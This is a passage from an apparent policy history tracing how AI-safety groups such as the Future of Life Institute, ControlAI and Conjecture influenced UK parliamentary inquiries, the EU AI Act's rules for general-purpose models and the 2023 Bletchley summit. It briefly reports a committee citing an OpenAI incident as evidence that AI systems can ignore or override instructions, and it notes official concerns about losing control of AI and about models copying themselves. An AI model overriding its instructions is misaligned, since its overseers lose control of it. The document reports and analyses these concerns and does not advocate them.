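One recommendation closely resembles Russell's evidence. He had argued that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, instead of building safe systems. The committee asked the institute for ways to encourage systems that are "safe by design, rather than focusing on retrospective guardrails". Russell is a plausible source for this, though John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical engineering, had made the related point that the aviation industry designs software so that engineers can find faults quickly.

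The government published its white paper response four days after the Lords report. Peers had asked ministers to use that response to give, among other things, an initial position on who is legally liable for harm from a model. Four days was too short for ministers to do that, so the lack of change in the response is weak evidence of how persuasive the peers were.

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, as recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By then an election had replaced the ministers the committee had addressed it to. One peer said in a debate on the report that they were "deeply worried" about the rapid pace of AI development, according to Hansard.

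### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, reached a very different view of superintelligence two and a half years later. In its inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee asked what rules the UK might need to protect human rights as companies develop and use AI. The deadline for written evidence was 5 September 2025. An organisation worried about losing control of AI had to present that risk as a human rights problem.

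The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, on 17 December 2025. Yampolskiy has long argued that people will not be able to control superintelligence. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior AI minister, appeared before the committee on 25 February 2026.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI regulation on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI bill covering every sector and for a single independent oversight body. High-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* also lists a ban on developing very powerful systems, such as superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as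 well as people). The committee left the details of its proposed bans to a public consultation.

This was close to ControlAI's central demand, and Yampolskiy's evidence may have contributed to it. But there are at least three other explanations.

Alex Sobel was chair when the committee published its report, and in the same month he introduced the superintelligence bill that ControlAI had written. Lord Alton had chaired the hearings in December and February. If ControlAI persuaded Sobel directly, the formal evidence may have mattered little.

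Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 made Yampolskiy more convincing in August to members who had doubted him in December. The committee cited it as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The incident happened ten months after the deadline for written evidence.

The demand also appeared in the press. In December 2025, the Labour news site LabourList published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, which called for a bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, with the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) as the regulator. The committee preferred a new statutory body, so it did not copy that proposal in full.

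Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is easier to discount as an influence on the report. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* noted that the report came days after he called for the industry to slow down. The gap was two days, and a committee can't plausibly write and agree a report that quickly.

Superintelligence was also only a small part of the committee's inquiry, which mainly concerned discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. Campaigners on those issues had their own reasons to want approval before release, so an alignment organisation could not take sole credit for that recommendation, even if its submission had asked for it.

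Official bodies did not always persuade the committee either. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", but the committee concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

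### One request, from submission to law

Baoli Zhao, an AI entrepreneur, sent evidence to the Lords inquiry. He is not a known member of the alignment community, but he asked for something many of its members want, and his request can be traced over three years.

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Call for evidence | July to September 2023 | Peers ask whether the white paper deals adequately with large language models |
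| Submission | Before the deadline | Zhao argues that it should have given more consideration to "mandatory compliance testing" |
| Citation | 2 February 2024 | The committee cites Zhao in its discussion of testing |
| Recommendation | 2 February 2024 | The committee calls for mandatory safety tests and powers to suspend a model's release |
| Government policy | 6 February 2024 | Ministers keep their non-statutory approach |
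| Debate | 21 November 2024 | The House of Lords debates the report |
| Law | September 2026 | Regulators still have no power to test AI systems before release |

The last row comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It adds that companies deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. Zhao's request got as far as a committee recommendation, and there is no final text to compare it with.

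Even at the committee stage, Zhao's influence is doubtful. Peers cited him in a footnote shortly before recommending what he had asked for, which is more than most outsiders achieve. But they also cited the Law Society, which wanted firmer requirements for dangerous capabilities, and noted that large technology companies had led many of the calls for more testing. In October 2023 the White House had ordered American developers to share safety test results. The committee could have made the same recommendation without Zhao's submission.

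### What a footnote can and can't show

Committees also cite work they don't agree with. The Lords committee cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction warning in its discussion of existential risk, a few paragraphs before saying it hoped such concerns would decline. Conjecture appears in a footnote to the committee's discussion of conflicts of interest because Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, had invested in it. The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments and later policy changes, but it wanted more openness about such appointments.

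Counting citations doesn't show how much a written submission influenced an inquiry. The committee cited Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, in at least eight footnotes. The firm warned that large AI companies could use speculative claims about risk to protect themselves from competition. Peers shared its concern about regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they regulate. However, Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence had given the same warning in person.

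GovAI sent the Lords committee nothing, but peers cited its paper on openly released models when they explained that nobody can withdraw such a model if it later proves dangerous. They also cited research by METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do, in their discussion of AI agents acting on their own. For these two groups, publishing a paper that the committee's staff could find had some of the effect of a submission.

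Citations can also fail to show which researcher an idea came from. A researcher might persuade an official, who puts the point in a government paper, which a committee then cites. The Lords committee relied on a government discussion paper of October 2023 for part of its account of existential risk. A reader of the footnote sees the department's name and can't tell whose research convinced the officials.

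The best evidence of influence would be an unusual request, made by only one respondent, that appears in similar words in the next draft. Russell's remark about safe design is the closest example among these cases. Broad requests, such as those for compulsory testing, are much harder to trace to any one respondent because so many people make them.

### Responses to the European Commission

The EU's 2020 consultation on AI allows a broader comparison because its questionnaire asked everyone the same questions, with answers on a numerical scale. It ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020 and received 1,216 responses. Tallberg and colleagues excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, leaving 505 in their study. Of these, 201 came from businesses, 109 from NGOs, 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others such as trade unions and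 public authorities.

The researchers averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about possible harms from AI, where 5 meant a concern was very important. They did the same with six questions about mandatory rules, such as requirements for human oversight and accurate systems. They used regression models to estimate the average for each type of respondent.

| Respondent | Concern about AI (1 to 5) | Support for strict rules (1 to 5) |
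|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted looser rules, but they still scored above 4 on regulation. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. In written comments, the defence and aerospace company Thales wanted more attention to AI's benefits, while PICUM, an NGO that supports undocumented migrants, was worried about AI's use in policing and immigration control.

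NGOs already scored near the top of the scale, so it can't distinguish people who wanted firm rules from people who wanted far stricter ones. An organisation that favoured stopping the most dangerous research could score only slightly higher than one that wanted better record-keeping.

The questions also fitted the alignment community's concerns poorly. They listed six possible harms, which were danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable actions, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI could tick "safety" and explain the worry in a comment, but the study's scores use only the numerical answers. The main sample also excludes non-EU organisations without an EU office, and many of the community's largest groups are in the United States and Britain.

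In April and May 2025, the Commission consulted on which AI models count as general-purpose under the AI Act. Its provisional approach would presume a model was general-purpose if its developer had used more than 10²² calculations to train it. The final guidelines, published in July, raised the threshold tenfold, to 10²³.

Small developers stood to benefit from the change because it took some of their models out of scope. A safety researcher might also have supported it, so that regulators could concentrate on the largest models. The Commission's own technical staff could equally have decided the first figure was too low.

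## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The 10²³ threshold matters because the AI Act puts legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal, of 21 April 2021, contained no such duties and sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A system for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, so its provider would have had to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, while the provider of a spam filter would have had almost no duties.

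A large language model has no single intended purpose, so the proposal's categories did not fit it. If a small German firm had built a recruitment tool on an American company's model, the firm would have had to meet the high-risk requirements for the whole product, including the parts only the American company understood.

The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 and objected to this gap from the start. On 4 August it published its first paper on the proposal, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). The Institute's main requests were that the act account for AI's full and future risks, better protect fundamental rights and boost innovation (summarised in the literature note *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*). The paper's examples included the language model GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with violence. According to its *Strengthening the European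 Union AI Act*, the Institute developed its position with researchers and think tanks such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley.

### The first Council texts, 2021 to 2022

The Council initially moved in the opposite direction. Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency, collected written comments from 18 member states, according to the Council of the EU. It circulated a partial redraft in late November 2021. Under the new text, as quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), releasing a general-purpose system would not "as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the act. Duties would arise only when someone used the system in a high-risk application.

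Several critics attacked the exclusion in early 2022. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, argued that it would leave small European companies with requirements they could not meet. Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, proposed covering general-purpose systems in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee. In March the Future of Life Institute published its own draft articles in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). These would have required developers to meet the act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse and submit to an outside assessment before release. The Institute credited Voss with suggesting a version of the idea earlier and repeated ALLAI's argument about small companies.

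Parliament held a hearing on the act on 21 March 2022. Jones (2022) reports in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told MEPs the draft was not future-proof. Russell said many AI researchers found the exemption of general-purpose systems puzzling. ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, compared these systems to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how a buyer will use them. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs steering the act through Parliament, wanted "as few exclusions as possible".

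France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and replaced the Slovenian article on 13 May. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that three new articles, 4a to 4c, covered general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes. The Institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the change under the heading "France backs major FLI position". It noted that the Institute had called for the change since the Commission's first draft, and had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants just before the French text appeared.

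Earlier drafts weaken the textual evidence for that claim. The Institute's March paper also numbered its articles 4a to 4c and defined general-purpose systems with a similar list of functions, beginning with image and speech recognition. But the Institute had copied that list almost word for word from the Slovenian text, and the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) says France was already considering moving the article to 4a.

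The workshop is weak evidence too, since parliamentary assistants work for MEPs and the French text came from the Council. Contact with French officials before May would be stronger evidence, but the newsletter mentions none. France's stated reason, a fair sharing of responsibilities along the chain from developer to user, was the Institute's argument but also ALLAI's.

### Parliament writes the duties into the law

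Technology companies tried to reverse the French presidency's change. Microsoft told the Czech presidency that followed that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter, *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022*, in addition to its own papers.

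The member states unanimously adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They kept general-purpose systems in the act but left the Commission to adapt the duties later through implementing acts, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported. Under their position, a developer could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

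In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory judged in early 2023 that the companies had got what they wanted, because both the Council and Parliament had postponed the discussion of general-purpose AI. By then ChatGPT had changed the politics. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

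Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, three months after the Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. MEPs wrote duties directly into the law for "foundation models", which other companies can adapt for many tasks. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory describes the duties as due diligence in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published by Social Europe. Developers would have to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and limit their environmental impact.

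The following month, Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out in *FLI Position Paper* what the Institute wanted from the trilogue. They praised Parliament for giving most of the responsibility to developers, but asked for further checks on them.

### November and December 2023

European companies led the opposition in public. In the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, they complained that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". Vranken counts 150 signatory companies and names Cédric O, a former French digital minister, among the initiators. O also handled EU relations for Mistral AI, a French start-up that builds such models. In October, officials from France, Germany and Italy met with the industry to discuss cooperation on AI.

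In November, the three governments proposed leaving foundation models to self-regulation, and the trilogue stalled. Their proposal would still have had the act regulate applications, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*.

The Future of Life Institute responded with a campaign under the hashtag #SaveTheEUAIAct. Its *Save the EU AI Act* urged legislators to keep the rules and linked to a table comparing the rival proposals, an article arguing that the exemption would hurt start-ups, and polling by ControlAI and YouGov. The Institute also published *Protect the EU AI Act*, a rebuttal of the three governments' arguments.

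The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 smaller technology businesses, also opposed the exemption. So did the AI4People Institute, a Brussels-based AI ethics organisation, in its *Letter to Mr Macron, Mrs Meloni, Mr Scholz* (2023). Parliament refused to give up its rules.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, offered member states a compromise on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise proposed limited duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for models with "systemic risk". It would presume that a model had the most advanced capabilities if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it significantly affected the EU market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users. Open models were still in dispute in a December draft, the *Compromise proposal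 on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in which negotiators had bracketed some of the duties.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

### What the final regulation requires

The regulation has two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

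A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to make it behave dangerously. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A provider can use the Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

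The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetical steps such as a multiplication. That is a hundred times the 10²³ used in the Commission's guidelines to identify general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would just pass the threshold:

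6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵

The threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. As methods improve, developers can often get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it. The law allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model, though above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The number of business users remains one of the factors the Commission considers.

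The negotiators made the Spanish draft stricter by cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. They also relaxed its requirement that every provider evaluate its model, which in the regulation applies only to models with systemic risk.

### Politico's profile and the newsletter

Politico profiled the Institute's Brussels office after Elon Musk, one of its donors, took over Twitter in October 2022. According to the profile, which NEWS.am summarized, a team of three had influenced some of the act's most controversial elements over the previous year, and Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Most people agreed that the Institute had been effective, although some worried that its interest in unlikely threats could distract from more pressing ones.

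The summary quotes Mark Brakel, the Institute's European policy director, on failures that had already happened, such as plane crashes in which pilots could not override the autopilot. It also quotes Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, who called the Institute's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise, but thought them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

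Zenner worked on the act, so he was well placed to judge the Institute. He was also judging an ally, because Voss had proposed covering general-purpose AI before the Institute published its draft articles. He praised the staff's competence but did not credit them with any particular clause. The verdict on Google and Microsoft was premature, because the Council then left the duties to implementing acts.

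The profile also described a campaign on manipulative AI. The Commission had proposed banning harmful "subliminal" techniques, and Brakel thought the word would create loopholes. Tudorache was pushing for a broader ban, and the ban in the final act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. In March 2022 the Institute had asked for the ban to cover harm to society as a whole, but the final act does not include this.

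The Institute also runs a public website with a searchable copy of the act and a tool for checking which duties apply to a company. Its researcher Risto Uuk started a fortnightly newsletter about the act. According to the sign-up page (Uuk, 2021, in *The AI Act*), the newsletter now has more than 40,000 subscribers and is the "go-to resource for EU policymakers".

The subscriber count comes from the Institute itself and doesn't separate policymakers from lawyers or companies trying to comply. A newsletter can still help a small group by making its name familiar and letting it choose which developments busy readers hear about. Outsiders continue to use the Institute's expertise. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a think-tank paper on the Code of Practice, Torchio and Goodger (2025) thank the Institute's experts for their contributions. None of this shows that the newsletter led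 to a change in the law.

### Six requests compared with the regulation

Brakel and Uuk's July 2023 paper is a good basis for measuring preference attainment because it contains specific requests and appeared before the final negotiations. The table compares six of those requests with the regulation and shows whether Parliament or the Council had already taken the same position.

| Request | Already in a negotiating text? | Final regulation | Result |
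|---|---|---|---|
| One legal category that includes foundation models and generative AI | Yes, the Council's | Uses a single category, general-purpose AI | Adopted |
| No opt-out for developers that rule out high-risk uses | Yes, Parliament's | Duties for models apply whatever the instructions say | Adopted |
| A new EU agency for AI | Yes, Parliament's | Creates an AI Office inside the Commission | Partly adopted |
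| "Know your customer" checks on companies that build on a model | No | Contains no such duty | Rejected |
| Outside assessment of every general-purpose system before release | No | Lets developers evaluate their own models | Rejected |
| Access to advanced models for vetted researchers | No | Lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate models | Rejected |

The "know your customer" request would have required developers to find out what their business customers planned to do with a model, check on them regularly and cut off access if necessary. Brakel and Uuk borrowed the idea from banking and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI supported versions of it. The negotiators still left it out.

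A strict marker could count two of the adopted recommendations as only partly adopted. The Institute wanted a single category partly so that every developer would have the same duties, but the regulation created two levels. The regulation also keeps a narrower opt-out for finished AI systems. A provider that has clearly said nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one need not give documentation to a company that does so anyway.

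Counting a partial adoption as half, the regulation scores 2.5 out of 6. The Commission's 2021 proposal scores 0, the Council's position 1 and Parliament's position 2. The calculation used earlier for the invented bill gives the Institute's gain over each of these texts:

- Compared with the Commission's proposal: |6 − 0| − |6 − 2.5| = 2.5
- Compared with the Council's position: |6 − 1| − |6 − 2.5| = 1.5
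- Compared with Parliament's position: |6 − 2| − |6 − 2.5| = 0.5

The Institute therefore gained a lot between 2021 and 2024, but little of that came after Parliament's vote in June 2023. Every request it won, wholly or partly, was already in one of the two negotiating texts, and the three that were in neither all failed. The negotiators were willing to add new ideas, such as the computing threshold, which was in neither text and which the July paper had not requested.

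### Rival explanations

France had put general-purpose AI into the act six months before ChatGPT was released, so the release can't explain its inclusion. It is a better explanation for the strength of the rules. In December 2022 the Council left the details for later, but by June 2023 Parliament had written them into its text. Gstrein and colleagues describe that text as the first to take full account of the new systems. Other products had already attracted attention in 2022. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* mentions GPT-3 and the image generators DALL·E and Stable Diffusion as systems readers might have heard of.

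Researchers who did not share the alignment community's priorities asked for many of the same rules. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, published a brief with experts from Mozilla, Yale and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the alignment community, co-wrote it, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it.

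The brief argued that general-purpose AI had already caused wide-ranging harm, and that companies building applications could not fix faults in the underlying model. It called for a broad definition of general-purpose AI, like the Council's, and rules for every stage of a product's life. It also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Three months later, Brakel and Uuk criticised the Council's opt-out on similar grounds.

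The two groups disagreed about testing. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to check models against a range of benchmarks before release, including for dangerous capabilities. The AI Now brief warned that narrow evaluation methods could turn into a superficial box-ticking exercise. Either group could have persuaded negotiators to remove the opt-out, but a rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would have been clearer evidence of the alignment community's influence.

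Legislators also had their own aims. According to the Spanish note, the Council and Parliament had both wanted to distribute responsibility more fairly between developers and the companies that use their models. Most of the large developers were American and most of the European companies were users, so an MEP could support the rules purely to protect European businesses. The Institute made this argument repeatedly and may have helped persuade legislators, though they may have already believed it.

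Companies lobbied hard in the opposite direction. According to Vranken, 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–2022, and 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. These figures come from a campaigner and, like the UK ministerial returns, show only who got meetings.

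Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, argues that small European companies had more effect on the rules than large American ones. Wang traced the process from June 2022 to December 2023 and found that legislators resisted the large firms until the summer of 2023, then made major concessions after Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha became heavily involved. The start-ups had better access to their own governments, and their interests matched Europe's wish for technological independence.

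This is an undergraduate thesis, and it contradicts Corporate Europe Observatory's view that the large firms had already succeeded by early 2023. The two accounts may describe different lobbying successes, since the large companies helped delay detailed duties in 2022 and the start-ups helped weaken Parliament's version a year later. Both successes make it harder to explain the survival of any binding rules by industry pressure alone, so the rules' defenders may have had some influence.

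### What the Institute can plausibly claim

The Institute's strongest claim to influence is that it helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda before ChatGPT. It raised the problem within months of the Commission's proposal, offered draft articles and spoke at the hearing where Tudorache supported a wider scope. But ALLAI and Voss share the credit. Both were working on the issue by early 2022, so legislators would probably have discussed it without the Institute, though perhaps later or in less technical detail.

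The Institute can also claim to have helped defend the rules in November 2023. How much it helped can't be determined from the public record, because Parliament, small businesses and other campaigners defended them too. The same applies to the removal of the opt-out. The Institute has no good claim to credit for the 10²⁵ threshold, and the two levels of duty are contrary to its July request.

The alignment community as a whole has a somewhat stronger claim to have influenced the act's description of systemic risk. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Few people outside the community were using that language in 2021. However, the recital attributes the concerns to "international approaches", and attendees at the Bletchley summit had discussed them a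 month before the deal. The negotiators may have taken the wording from governments that had listened to alignment researchers.

The files behind Voss's draft opinion may contain more evidence about the Institute's early role. If the Institute sent his office wording on general-purpose AI before he wrote the opinion, his proposal would be part of the Institute's influence rather than a rival explanation.

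## Public warnings and the UK's change of course in 2023

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the UK had no AI bill that outsiders could try to get amended. Researchers who wanted the British government to worry about losing control of AI could only make their case in public or in private. Ministers mentioned the subject in only part of one sentence in a March 2023 policy paper, but hosted an international summit on it that November.

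### March to June 2023

In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told MPs on the Commons Science and Technology Committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, told the committee that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*.

Ministers showed little sign of having listened when they published the white paper on 29 March. They mentioned existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, only as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a new central team would monitor. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quoted the line in its response, where one researcher called it encouraging. The UK government thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on large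 language models, but it asked respondents whether computing power would be a useful measure for governing them, an idea that EU negotiators later put into the AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March, came out at almost the same time. Its hundreds of signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Skidelsky (2023) noted in *FrankenTech*. They asked laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Most newspapers did not cover the letter until around 29 March, when officials had already finished the white paper.

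Ian Hogarth's essay followed in the *Financial Times* on 13 April. Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, described a London dinner at which a researcher told him that AI as capable as people could arrive at any time. Afterwards he thought about his four-year-old child and became angry that a few private companies were making decisions about such AI without democratic oversight. He called what they were trying to build "God-like AI". He wrote that many of the people racing to build it privately admitted they had no way to slow down, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in. Ministers may have found that reassuring, because it suggested that industry would not resist intervention.

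The immediate effect was small. In late April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had first mentioned in March. The New Statesman pointed out in June that officials put less emphasis on safety than on building "sovereign" capabilities to help public services.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement from that day, lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Hayward (2023) reports in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders agreed that "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three company heads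 from the Downing Street meeting signed the statement.

Sunak announced the summit in early June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic" about AI, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about its dangers. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he also announced that the three companies had promised to give the government "early or priority access" to their models.

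The taskforce offers a way to date the change, because officials described its purpose several times that spring.

| Date in 2023 | Stated purpose of the taskforce | Most recent public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| March | Building UK capability in large models | Oxford researchers' evidence to MPs |
| Late April | Mainly "sovereign" capability for public services and growth, with less emphasis on safety | Pause letter and Hogarth's essay |
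| 24 May | Capability, and also "approaches to AI safety" | Pause letter and Hogarth's essay |
| 12 June | "Cutting-edge safety research" | Extinction statement |

Officials emphasised capability more than safety in April, but by 12 June Sunak was presenting the taskforce as a safety project. The pause letter and the essay could have contributed to this shift. So could Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who left Google in early May to speak freely about AI's dangers. The extinction statement probably strengthened a change already under way, since the joint statement of 24 May had given the taskforce a part in shaping international approaches to safety. Hogarth became the taskforce's chair on 18 June, after the emphasis had shifted.

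### Conjecture, Connor Leahy and the Bletchley summit

Connor Leahy was then chief executive of Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on alignment. He signed the pause letter, and in a series of interviews, including one with CNN in May, he argued that companies were racing to build systems nobody knew how to control. Andrea Miotti, who went on to lead ControlAI, was Conjecture's head of strategy.

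Leahy's effect on ministers is hard to separate from Hogarth's. Both men spoke of "God-like AI" and addressed the same readers in the same weeks, and Hogarth had invested in Leahy's company, Conjecture. A minister who heard the argument from both may have thought that two unconnected people had reached the same conclusion.

By the autumn, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was using similar language. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reports that in a speech on 26 October he warned that humanity could lose control of AI "completely" to a superintelligence, which could lead to extinction. He added that there was no cause for alarm yet, and he spent much of the speech on AI's benefits.

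The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Leahy attended, and Conjecture was among the companies on the official guest list. He had worried beforehand that the meeting would fail to address the most extreme danger. He wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use to train a model, but they did not agree to this.

Participants at the summit did agree on several smaller things, which Gill (2023) lists in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. Developers would submit new models for governments to test. Britain would set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair an international report on the state of the science, and other countries would host further summits. Gill, who works at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought this was close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.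 Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found few details on how early access to the models would work.

The companies largely settled those details. According to TIME, the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted they should not have made it. The government depended on the companies' goodwill for any access, and much of the testing it wanted needed only a chat interface. Officials also worried that company staff could watch the tests. In a later compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models.

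The institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, but it often kept the results private and did not report whether companies had acted on them.

The pause letter's signatories did not get a pause. Those who signed the extinction statement did better, but they had asked only that the risk be treated as a priority, and almost any serious government activity on AI would have met that request. The fact that the summit took place is therefore poor evidence that the statement caused it.

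### How the press explained the change

Journalists reconstructed these events at least three times. Politico published its account in September 2023, while the summit was still being planned, drawing on named critics, a memo from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a researcher who asked for anonymity, and public funding records. It attributed the events mainly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. According to Politico, Sunak's contacts at the laboratories and advisers who sympathised with the movement's concerns moved existential risk up the agenda.

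The memo is the best evidence in that account. It records that the Centre presented Sunak's special advisers and senior officials with a paper on regulating the most advanced models. In September the government said the summit would concentrate on "frontier AI", the paper's subject. Funding links are weaker evidence because they show who knew whom but not who changed a decision. A government spokesperson disputed that the movement had influenced policy.

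TIME relied on people who had worked in or near government, including two who knew about the Downing Street meeting. They described Sunak as the one directing events. They said that after some polite talk about economic opportunities, he surprised the company heads by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

If that conversation was about a published document, it can't have happened quite as described, because the meeting took place on 24 May and the Center for AI Safety didn't release the statement until 30 May. The company heads may already have signed, and Sunak may have seen the text in advance. Or the two sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two memories. If Sunak did have an advance copy, someone got it to him privately, and the influence didn't come only from the public statement.

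Dunn's account in the New Statesman, based on interviews with dozens of mostly anonymous officials, advisers and others, starts earlier. Henry de Zoete, who had worked in Silicon Valley with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing fake of Sunak's voice.

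| Account | Main sources | Gives most weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2023 | Named critics, a think-tank memo, funding records | Effective altruists and sympathetic advisers |
| TIME, January 2025 | People in or close to government | Sunak and his officials |
| Dunn, April 2026 | Mostly anonymous officials and advisers | De Zoete and the company heads |

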